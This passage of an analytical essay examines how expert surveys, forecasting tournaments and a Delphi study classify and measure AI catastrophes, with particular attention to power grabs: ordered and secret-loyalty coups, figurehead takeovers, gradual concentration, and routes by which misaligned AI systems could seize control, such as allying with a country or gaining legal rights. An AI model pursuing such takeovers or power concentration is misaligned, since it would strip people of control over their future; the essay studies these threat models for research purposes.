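| Figurehead takeover | Misuse or a misaligned-AI scenario | Fits both, and no rule gives either priority |
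| Gradual concentration | Misuse or "other" | Depends on whether mostly lawful steps can be misuse |

In a figurehead takeover, a person intentionally misuses AI, but AI systems with their own aims end up in control. This could fit either misuse or a misaligned-AI scenario, since none of the three misaligned-AI scenarios excludes misuse. Only part 1 of "What failure looks like" excludes futures that fit another of the three. Gradual concentration of power is difficult to classify because a firm like the fictional Apex AI breaks few rules. A respondent who thinks of misuse as wrongdoing would probably put it under "other".

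Some respondents seem to have put human takeovers under "other" even when misuse was available. Martin, whose report *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, could read everything respondents wrote about their "other" scenarios. He added a totalitarianism category to his own scheme for answers that described a world that was too stable, rather than one falling apart. He calls the survey's misuse category "destructive" and associates it with terrorists using AI weapons.

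The blogger Scott Alexander, who discussed the unpublished full paper in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, understood misuse more broadly, to include a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent and entrench itself forever, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. Martin would put both under totalitarianism. The two had seen more than the published summary and still disagreed about what misuse covered, so the respondents probably did too. Human takeovers are probably spread across misuse, war and "other", and nobody can work out the proportions from the published figures.

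Martin's scheme sorts catastrophes by their outcome, which shifts the boundaries between categories again. In his scenario "2084", China conquers its neighbours with the help of AI and then establishes a global totalitarian state. He puts this under totalitarianism, but a survey respondent could have called it war. In "Unchallengeable Monopoly", a dominant AI company manipulates the public and escapes regulation. This is close to gradual concentration, but Martin lists it under "decay", along with collapsing infrastructure and mass terrorism.

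### How the researchers divided the probability

The published averages differ little between the named scenarios.

| Option | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 10% to 12.5% | 15% to 18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

The individual answers differed much more. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or higher. 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Clarke and colleagues found that answers were, on average, 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean. This distance would be zero if everyone agreed, and about 28 points if respondents were split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

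Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. On a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6 (as sure as one can be about the odds of a fair die), their median confidence was 2. The high figure for "other" adds to the uncertainty, because most of the scenarios respondents described there had no public write-up.

The average also depends on who was invited to take the survey. According to Alexander, governance and policy people were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical people were more worried about misaligned AI. He found the exact difference hard to read from the graphs, but thought it was roughly 10% versus 15%. A survey with more governance researchers might therefore have given a higher figure for misuse.

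### Why the medians don't add up

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although the options are supposed to cover every AI catastrophe. The three misaligned-AI scenarios have medians of at most 12.5% each. These add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave the three scenarios 50% together.

Both figures can be right, because the median for one scenario and the median for the total can come from different people. Here are three invented respondents who each have a different favourite:

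| Respondent | Superintelligence | Failure, part 2 | Failure, part 1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Chloe | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |

Ana, Ben and Chloe each give the three scenarios 50% in total, but the medians add up to only 30%. Each column contains one high answer, and the median would be the same whether that answer were 11% or 90%. The mean depends on how high that answer is, and the three means add up to 50%. Means always add up to the mean total when the same people answer every question. The survey's actual means for the three scenarios were 16%, 16% and 18%, so its results look much like those in the example.

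Martin adds the medians when he writes that war, misuse and "other" covered around 40% of the probability. The mean total for the three misaligned-AI scenarios was 49%, which leaves 51% for everything else. Most human takeovers fall in that remainder, so adding medians makes the share that could include them look about 11 points smaller than it was. A commenter on the survey who maintains a public database of existential risk estimates entered all six medians there without noting this problem.

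### A figure that doesn't match

A follow-up post by Martin's team on AI takeover scenarios gives a different breakdown, with 49% for the three misaligned-AI scenarios, 25% for "other", and 26% for war and misuse together, which it describes as risks that aren't AI takeover. But Clarke and colleagues report a mean of at least 15% for every named scenario, so war and misuse should total at least 30%, or 29% if both means were rounded up from 14.5%.

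The likely reason is that somebody calculated the 26% by subtracting 49% and 25% from 100%. This would be correct if all six means came from the same people, but Clarke explained in a comment that he and his colleagues had asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Skipped answers can push the sum of the means above 100%. If one respondent gives 30% to misuse and 70% to everything else, while another skips misuse and gives 100% to everything else, the mean for misuse is 30%, because only one person answered. The mean for everything else is 85%, so the two means add up to 115%. The survey's means also add up to more than 100%. The three misaligned-AI scenarios contribute 50%, war and misuse at least 30%, and "other" 25%, for a total of at least 105%. Rounding could explain some of the excess, but the unrounded total would still be at least 102%.

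Overlap between the scenarios could have the same effect if it led some respondents to give answers that added up to more than 100%. Clarke and colleagues published only an abbreviated version of their results and offered the rest on request, so readers can't tell from the public figures which explanation is right. On the published means, war and misuse together received between 30% and 36%. The 26% is best treated as a remainder. Its label is also doubtful, because any respondent who counted a figurehead takeover as misuse placed a future that AI systems end up controlling among the risks that "aren't AI takeover".

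Clarke discouraged readers from relying heavily on the split. When a commenter used it to compare the importance of alignment work and cooperation work, he replied that respondents had been very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that some kinds of cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

### The pull towards an even split

The results might reflect the list of options more than the researchers' beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about the six options might give each one sixth, or 16.7%, and the means for the named scenarios were all close to this, at 15% to 18%. Three of the six options were misaligned-AI scenarios, and together they received almost exactly half of the probability.

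*Partition dependence* is the tendency for probability estimates to change with the number of options the possibilities are divided into. Fox and Clemen (2005) found it in five studies, reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suggest that people first give every listed option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

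A change of wording alone can shift people's probability estimates. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, which draws their estimates towards 50%. If the question is whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days, which draws their estimates towards 14%. The psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published experiments of this kind in 2003. In one, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% with the wording that suggested two possibilities, and 23% with the wording that suggested a choice among all the applicants.

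In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in most cases, including the job applicant, but it was weaker. They did not find it consistently for one of the original questions or in an experiment where people chose between two bets. Partition dependence is therefore real, but its size in one setting does not reliably predict its size in another.

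The AI researchers had some protection against this pull, because they knew the field and were supposed to skip scenarios they had barely considered. But their low confidence may have made them more susceptible. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models how people arrive at probability judgments, predicts a stronger pull when people know less or feel less confident, and earlier experiments support this.

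Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on four areas of risk, pointed out in his summary of the survey that individual researchers had not spread their probability evenly. The published figures support this. An even split would give every option 16.7%, but 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, so at most 4% can have divided the probability evenly. Averages can be close to even when people strongly favour different scenarios, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do.

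Shah's point rules out the idea that respondents simply guessed evenly, but a partial pull could still have affected answers that look quite uneven. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of the person's support for the event and an even split. In simplified form, with n options,

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p.

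Here p is the probability the person would give without the pull, and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. Suppose that without the pull, someone would give six options 60%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 0%. With w = 0.3, they would answer 47%, 19%, 12%, 8.5%, 8.5% and 5%. The first option is still the clear favourite, but its probability is 13 points lower.

This formula also limits how strong the pull can have been. With six options, the lowest possible answer is w/6, which is the result when p is zero. The 77% of respondents who gave 5% or less to at least one scenario must therefore have had a w of 0.3 or less. If w was 0.3 for everyone, a mean of 15% corresponds to an underlying 14.3%, and the 25% for "other" to an underlying 28.6%. On this model, the researchers' views were close to evenly divided on average, and the list of options changed the figures only slightly.

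But the model assumes that the pull is equally strong for every option. A respondent might confidently dismiss two scenarios and then guess 25% for each of the other four. Her answers would look opinionated, and the formula would find no pull, even though the list had determined most of them. This pattern could be common, since 51% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least two scenarios.

An experiment could settle the matter by randomly giving researchers different lists, much as Ding and Feldman gave participants different wordings. One group would see the original six options, and the other would see four, with the three misaligned-AI scenarios combined into one option that kept all three descriptions in full. Both groups would read about the same dangers, so a difference between their answers couldn't be explained by one group forgetting a danger, as support theory would predict if the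 combined option were described more vaguely.

If the list has no effect, both groups should give misaligned AI about half the probability. An even split would give it 50% in the first group and 25% in the second, so a pull of w = 0.3 toward an even split would lower the second group's answer by 7.5 points. That difference could easily go unnoticed among 75 people who disagree as much as these did. A third group could see misuse divided into seizing power and causing mass deaths, which would also provide the missing estimate for human takeover.

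The layout would also need care. Prava, Clemen and colleagues, in *Partition dependence and carryover biases* (2016), found that the size of the bias can depend on the order of the questions and whether they appear on the same screen. They propose statistical corrections because careful design did not remove the bias. However, these corrections cannot show which list of scenarios is right. *How Many Alternatives?* (2009), published in *Social Epistemology*, observes that in many practical situations the division into possible outcomes is open to dispute or incomplete. The large share that Clarke and colleagues' respondents gave to "other" suggests that they thought this was true of the survey's scenarios.

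### Later attempts

No published survey appears to have repeated the exercise with researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists the only two surveys of AI safety and governance experts that its compilers knew of by May 2023. The more recent *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measures how convincing AI experts find various accounts of how AI could cause disaster, which may differ from how probable they consider each one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts rate 24 risks separately rather than dividing one catastrophe among them.

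The closest recent parallel is a survey of language models, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Each of the 241 models also had to choose the most likely primary cause of extinction or disempowerment from the four categories in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Models chose "rogue AI" in 88% of their answers, the race between AI developers and other competitors in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

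The models may still give malicious use some probability, because a forced choice records only the top answer. A model that gave rogue AI a 55% share and malicious use 45% would add nothing to the figure for malicious use. If Clarke and colleagues had asked for a single cause, the researchers they surveyed would each have named one scenario, and the results would have left out the probability they gave to all the others. The description of malicious use also did little to suggest a coup. Its examples were bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, and the use of AI for propaganda, censorship and surveillance.

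## Do forecasting tournaments count a power grab that kills few people?

A survey can use a word like "disempowerment" and let each respondent decide what it means. But the organisers of a forecasting tournament reward accurate forecasts, so they need *resolution criteria*, which are rules for deciding whether an event happened. For AI disasters, these criteria are usually based on the number of deaths. A coup that kills few people would then not count, even if the new regime stays in power permanently.

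The Brier score, a common way to mark forecasts, shows why the rules have to be clear. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

score = (p − x)².

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a coup a 10% chance scores 0.01 if there is no coup and 0.81 if there is one. But suppose a president wins an election, puts AI systems that obey only him in control of the army, and then ignores the courts. If the tournament's judges can't agree whether this was a coup, x has no value and the forecasts can't be scored.

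Deaths are easier to judge than power grabs, because demographers can estimate a population without deciding who really holds power or whether they gained it lawfully. Whether a power grab is permanent is even harder to judge, because no judge in 2100 could know that a dictatorship will last forever.

Organisers who ask about 2100 can't wait for the outcome before rewarding forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, describes one approach in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In a 2022 tournament, it tried out bonus payments for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. This method also depends on a shared definition, because a forecaster who is thinking of massacres can't sensibly predict the answers of people who are thinking of dictatorships.

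### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, took part between June and October 2022. These 169 forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and of extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

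The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. These figures are now dated, since the tournament ended just before ChatGPT's release.

A typical coup causes neither outcome. To count as a catastrophe, an event had to kill about 800 million of the roughly eight billion people alive in 2022. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, so someone could use AI to conquer the world, kill three times that share, and still not cause a catastrophe by the tournament's definition.

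Whether "caused by AI" includes things that people do with AI therefore affects how a coup is counted only if the coup kills a very large number of people. If a dictator orders autonomous weapons to kill a billion people, the deaths belong in the figure for all causes, but they belong in the AI figure only if a weapon that follows an order counts as the cause. The institute's announcement doesn't make clear whether it does.

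One reader supposed that the forecasters would have put existential risk somewhere between their figures for extinction and catastrophe. Existential risk here includes a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive. It must be at least as high as the extinction figure, because every extinction is an existential catastrophe. But it can exceed the catastrophe figure unless every existential catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity. An expert who gave the median answers of 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe could consistently put existential risk at 25%, if she expected enough permanent takeovers with few deaths.

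The tournament's sample also affects how much weight its figures deserve. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In the institute's separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect of the answer format was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because many experts had already considered the topic and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this when the results came out.

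### How dystopia dropped out of the definition

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up project that the institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, eleven were very worried about AI and the rest, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

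At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, down from 25%. The median sceptic gave 0.12%, up from 0.10%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse required one of two things to begin before 2100 and continue without a break for at least a million years:

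- the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars;
- the human population stays below one million.

The world economy produced roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so the first condition requires output to fall by about 99%. A dictator who rules the world through AI could easily have a growing economy and billions of subjects.

The designers had wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which also counts *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it can never escape. They interviewed experts and wrote several drafts, but found no satisfactory criteria for dystopia or for the loss of humanity's long-term potential. The worried experts who advised them thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger. A permanent world dictatorship is a standard example of dystopia, so leaving dystopia out removed the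 only part of the definition that most human takeovers could meet.

Extinction and collapse can be measured by the number of people alive, so it is clear what it would mean for the population to stay below one million, even if nobody could check. To recognise a dystopia, a judge must decide how bad life has to be, for how many people, and whether they have any way out. The time needed to check the answer can't have been the obstacle, because nobody can check a condition that lasts a million years.

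Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in an online discussion of the report that its definition would cover only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI takeover. He expects that, by default, the economy would grow enormously after a takeover and whoever was in power would keep some humans alive. He described several ways this could happen. AI systems might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people while seizing the world, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which would still support a very large population. They might gain control of an AI company, ally with a powerful country and gradually take it over, without ever having a good reason to kill large numbers of people. Or they might obtain legal rights and come to own most of the economy through peaceful competition.

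These are all AI takeovers, but Greenblatt added that a permanent totalitarian regime probably wouldn't lead to economic collapse or a tiny population either. A human ruler might well spare more people than a misaligned AI system, if only because he has relatives and supporters. So the definition may cover an even smaller share of human takeovers than of AI takeovers. In the invented example of 100 futures, the total would include two or three of the ten AI takeovers under Greenblatt's estimate, and perhaps none of the five human ones.

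To test whether their choice of outcome mattered, the designers had already asked participants how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% among the worried participants and 1% among the sceptics. The gap between the groups was still very large, and limited data suggested that the new outcome made little difference to which questions divided them. Greenblatt accepted that the worried participants seemed to disagree with him. If most of the takeovers they feared left a large part of humanity alive, their median answer would probably have been much lower than 32%.

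However, this check can't show how many catastrophes the definition leaves out, because both questions count deaths. A participant who gave a 15% chance to a permanent dictatorship that killed few people could not have included it in either answer. Both questions also exclude the peaceful takeovers in Greenblatt's list for the same reason.

The designers welcomed his examples and agreed that a better question should be about control of resources and power. They thought one of his suggestions was promising: AI systems have taken over when they could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Greenblatt also wanted to require that people had either not intended these systems to succeed them or had chosen successors that turned out badly misaligned. The revised test would count a figurehead takeover, but it would still exclude an ordered coup, in which a person controls the AI. A question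 writer could change the test to cover whoever is in control, human or AI, but would then have to explain how the new regime differs from dictators who can already kill and torture their subjects.

### Two wider questions in the same project

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants in what year they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". AI would have to dominate humans at least as completely as humans dominated other species in 2023 to meet this description. The median answer was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics.

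The designers added this question because some participants and early readers cared more about AI takeover than about mass death. The question requires no deaths, so it covers a figurehead takeover. But it excludes a dictator with obedient AI, since a human still determines what happens. It also includes futures that many people would welcome, in which humans freely choose to defer to AI advisers. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in its project summary that its definition of AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

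Another question did allow for human wrongdoing. It asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the two groups came much closer, with medians of 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. The outcomes were:

- AI causes extinction, whether intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse;
- misalignment causes the human population to fall by 50%;
- average human well-being falls below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

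The last outcome can include a human takeover that kills few people, but only if it leaves people miserable. If a dictator's AI systems keep his subjects healthy, fed and entertained, they might rate their lives at 6 out of 10, and his rule would not count toward the total. The list can also miss a violent takeover. If a dictator uses obedient AI to kill half of humanity, the second outcome excludes it because that outcome mentions only misalignment, and this is misuse. It would then count only under the last outcome, and only if the survivors were unhappy enough.

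Rosenberg and colleagues phrased these outcomes so that no two could apply to the same future, which means their probabilities can be added. But one outcome combines misuse with misalignment and accidents, so the total doesn't separate out any human takeovers it includes. The closer agreement also doesn't show that the sceptics take dictatorship seriously. The question widened the list of harms, but it also extended the period from 2100 to a thousand years, and the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over those centuries. The longer period alone may explain much of the change.

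### Questions about watchlists, elections and autocracy

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for earlier events that would help forecasters assess AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They used all of these to predict one outcome, a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause.

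The study ranked its questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate of the outcome being forecast. This puts questions about power at a disadvantage. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance and would still give it 2% after an AI-enabled coup. A question about coups then has no value of information for her, even if she thinks a coup is likely and would be terrible.

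One of the highest-ranked questions nevertheless concerned control over people's lives. An expert had proposed a "warning shot" in which AI shuts many people out of some important part of public administration, for instance by putting them on a blacklist. McCaslin and colleagues called the resulting question "administrative disempowerment". The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems do at least one of these things in some country:

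- deny at least 1% of the population access to all or a substantial part of their financial assets for a year, or block domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of national income for as long;
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months;
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months;
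- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

Human-directed AI can meet these conditions, since none of them requires the AI to act against its owner's wishes. The one on financial assets explicitly covers systems "deployed or contracted by an entity in that country". A president who told AI systems to strike opposition voters off the electoral roll could meet the condition on elections. However, most of the conditions require AI systems to be "responsible" for the restriction, and a judge could decide that the president who gave the order was responsible instead.

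The same conditions also cover events unrelated to a power grab. To give a sense of scale, McCaslin and colleagues note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019 and 2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. If AI systems had frozen enough accounts for long enough, the answer would be yes, even though nobody had seized power. A quick coup might meet none of the conditions. For example, combat robots could surround the White House without freezing any bank accounts. If the new ruler then cancelled the next election, it is unclear whether that would count as AI preventing anyone from taking part in it.

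The question's high rank is weak evidence about the danger. It came second in the study's comparison, with an average of 3.55% of the highest possible value, but only eight people rated the questions. One of them gave it 25%, which alone adds about 3.1 percentage points to an average over eight people. In a quicker round two months earlier, the same person had given it 1.8%.

The top-ranked question treats human intentions in the opposite way. It covers incidents in which AI systems kill more than a million people within a year and the world responds inadequately. A panel of experts must also find that the deaths "were not the intention" of any humans with at least nominal control over the AI's decisions. This excludes the killings in an ordered coup, because the leader intended them. It can also exclude killings in a figurehead takeover. If AI systems decide on a massacre and the powerless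 ruler approves it, a person with nominal control intended the deaths.

An expert proposed a scenario close to a human takeover, in which by 2070 AI can act competently and everyone is "at the whim of authoritarian states or a few powerful corporations". McCaslin and colleagues never turned this into a forecasting question, so nobody made a forecast about it. Their list marks it "not completed". They also left more than a dozen other ideas unfinished, including a new type of weapon and a world war amid widespread misinformation, so there is no reason to think they singled out concentrated power.

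Autocracy appears in two questions about the decline of social institutions. One of them, for 2050, can resolve positively if the share of countries that are autocracies, or the share of people living in them, has risen by at least 40% since 2022. The figures come from V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's political systems. The rise doesn't have to involve AI or a coup. The condition about people can't be met, because V-Dem reported that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2022, and a 40% increase would take this above 100%.

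### The 2026 forecasts

More recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters gave the probability, in each of two scenarios, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

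| Median expert forecast of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

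The threshold is the same as in the 2022 tournament, so these figures also leave out a coup that kills few people. It is less clear whether they include one that kills enough people to meet the threshold, because the institute describes the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. A war of conquest in which a dictator uses AI weapons is certainly AI-related, but some people would say the dictator, not the AI, directly caused it.

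The forecasters' explanations suggest that this ambiguity may have affected their answers. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate and substantial. Two experts who expected the same wars and pandemics could report different shares if they disagreed about how much AI has to contribute before a catastrophe counts as AI-related.

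A power grab would more easily meet the threshold in another question from the same wave, about an "AI-driven" event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Fighting in a capital city could easily kill 50 people. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. But forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate human weaponisation of AI less often. The 62% therefore reflects accidents and attacks much more than any coups.

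### Democracies that become authoritarian

Another question in the ninth wave was about political power and did not require any deaths. It was about how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. The index currently classes two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

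Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the largest economies to stay at roughly two. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more, and a 5% chance that it would reach five or more. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the 25% figure as the chance that two more of the "eight largest democracies" turn authoritarian. Those are the democracies among the largest economies, a list that leaves out populous democracies such as Indonesia and Brazil.

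This is one of the few forecasts that an AI-enabled coup could affect without killing anyone. The experts made their forecasts against a background of rapid AI progress, but the count isn't limited to changes brought about with AI. A democracy would add to it if an elected government gradually silenced the press and the courts, with or without AI, or if mass unemployment brought an authoritarian party to power. Those who expected higher numbers argued that AI strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, but a sitting government can use such tools to tighten its control without a coup.

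The threshold of four also misses a coup in the country that leads in AI, the case that Davidson and colleagues link to world domination. If that country were the United States and no other democracy fell, the count would rise only from two to three, so the published 25% doesn't include this outcome. The institute's summary doesn't give the chance that at least one of the eight becomes authoritarian, which must be at least as high as the chance that two do.

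The index may also be slow to reflect a power grab. It rates each country out of 10 and classifies it as authoritarian only at 4 or below, while countries between 4 and 6 are "hybrid regimes". A leader who used AI to seize power and controlled the army, but kept a weakened parliament and some independent newspapers, might leave his country in the hybrid group for years, so the count wouldn't change.

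The institute never combines the forecasts of catastrophe and authoritarian rule. Both assume rapid AI progress, but they are hard to add because they cover different periods and may overlap. A war that killed a tenth of humanity, for example, could also end democracy in several countries. The two outcomes are also not equally bad, since a country that turns authoritarian in 2035 may be free again by 2060. The institute's finding that AI accounts for two-thirds of global catastrophic risk therefore refers only to mass death and excludes the same report's forecasts about lost democracies.

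### The test cases under each set of criteria

The table assumes that each takeover lasts but kills few people. The column on mass death applies to both the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel.

| Test case | More than 10% of humanity dies | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Administrative disempowerment | Authoritarian states among the ten largest economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered coup | No | No | Only if AI then restricts enough people | Yes, if the country is one of the eight and its rating falls far enough |
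| Secret-loyalty coup | No | No | Same as for the ordered coup | Same as for the ordered coup |
| Figurehead takeover | No | No | Same as for the ordered coup | Same as for the ordered coup, even though no human rules |
| Gradual concentration | No | No | Possible without a coup | Only if political freedoms decline too |

How the figurehead takeover is counted depends most on the assumption about deaths. If the AI systems later kill the ruler and most other people, the event belongs in the columns on mass death or extinction. A forecaster would then count it as an AI catastrophe, and her answer would not show that it began with a human coup. Human takeovers can therefore raise these figures without being identified in them.

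Gradual concentration of power is hard to capture with any of these measures. A firm like Apex AI can gain power while elections and courts continue, so an index that rates elections and civil liberties might record no change for years. The question on administrative disempowerment could register the firm's power earlier if its systems began to decide who may hold certain jobs, but it would also count a government agency with an overly strict computer program.

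Better criteria seem possible. McCaslin and colleagues were willing to let expert panels judge whether humans had intended a massacre, and a panel could also judge whether a coup would have failed without AI. A forecasting question could combine that judgement with a public index, and count a country if its government changes unlawfully, its rating falls to authoritarian within three years, and most of the panel agree that the takeover would have failed without AI. Forecasters would then estimate the probability of the seizure of power itself. The question would cover an ordered coup and, if investigators uncovered the plot, a secret-loyalty coup. It would miss gradual concentration of power, and it couldn't establish that the new regime was permanent.

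## What happens when experts rate power concentration beside misuse and misalignment?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published by Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues in June 2026, reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 risks from AI, with separate headings for misuse, misalignment and concentrated power. The survey treats damage to democracy as a separate harm, so it can count a bloodless coup, which would add nothing to a forecast of mass deaths. The headings overlap so much that one coup could raise the figures for several of them.

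### How the study worked

The *Delphi method* collects expert opinion in several rounds. Participants answer alone, then see the others' answers and reasons and may change their own. Because the answers are anonymous, a famous professor's opinion carries no extra weight. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

The method should help separate real disagreement from misunderstanding, because experts who see each other's reasons may notice that they read a definition differently. However, they received feedback on one risk at a time. This could help them agree on what "power centralization" meant, but it didn't prompt them to ask whether a coup they had counted there also belonged under weapons.

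The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database in which Peter Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They sorted most of these into 24 categories, which they grouped into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human–computer interaction;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm;
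- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The misuse domain includes weapons and cyberattacks, the system safety domain includes "AI pursuing its own goals," and the socioeconomic domain includes power centralization.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralization, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. For each risk, MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study with the University of Queensland, asked how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years. The experts divided 100 points among the levels for each risk separately, whereas Clarke and colleagues' respondents had to divide one total among all the catastrophe scenarios.

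The experts rated the risks twice, under different assumptions. For "business as usual", they were to assume that organisations and governments would add no further measures against AI risks. For "pragmatic mitigations", they were to assume cost-effective efforts, but the scenario didn't specify any, so they may have imagined quite different policies.

### What counts as catastrophic

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm. These are three of them:

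| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
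| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

A coup in one country is therefore severe even if nobody dies, and it becomes catastrophic if the regime makes itself permanent. It is unclear whether "global" applies to the lock-in as well as the collapse, so experts could disagree about how to rate a permanent dictatorship in a single country. They also had to judge permanence by September 2030, when the five years end.

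A coup can also reach the top level in other ways. In a large economy it could easily cause losses of $100 billion, and the privacy column lists a "total surveillance state" as catastrophic. Experts had to combine all ten areas into one answer, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some may have focused on whichever area was easiest to measure. They also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe across areas, since authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

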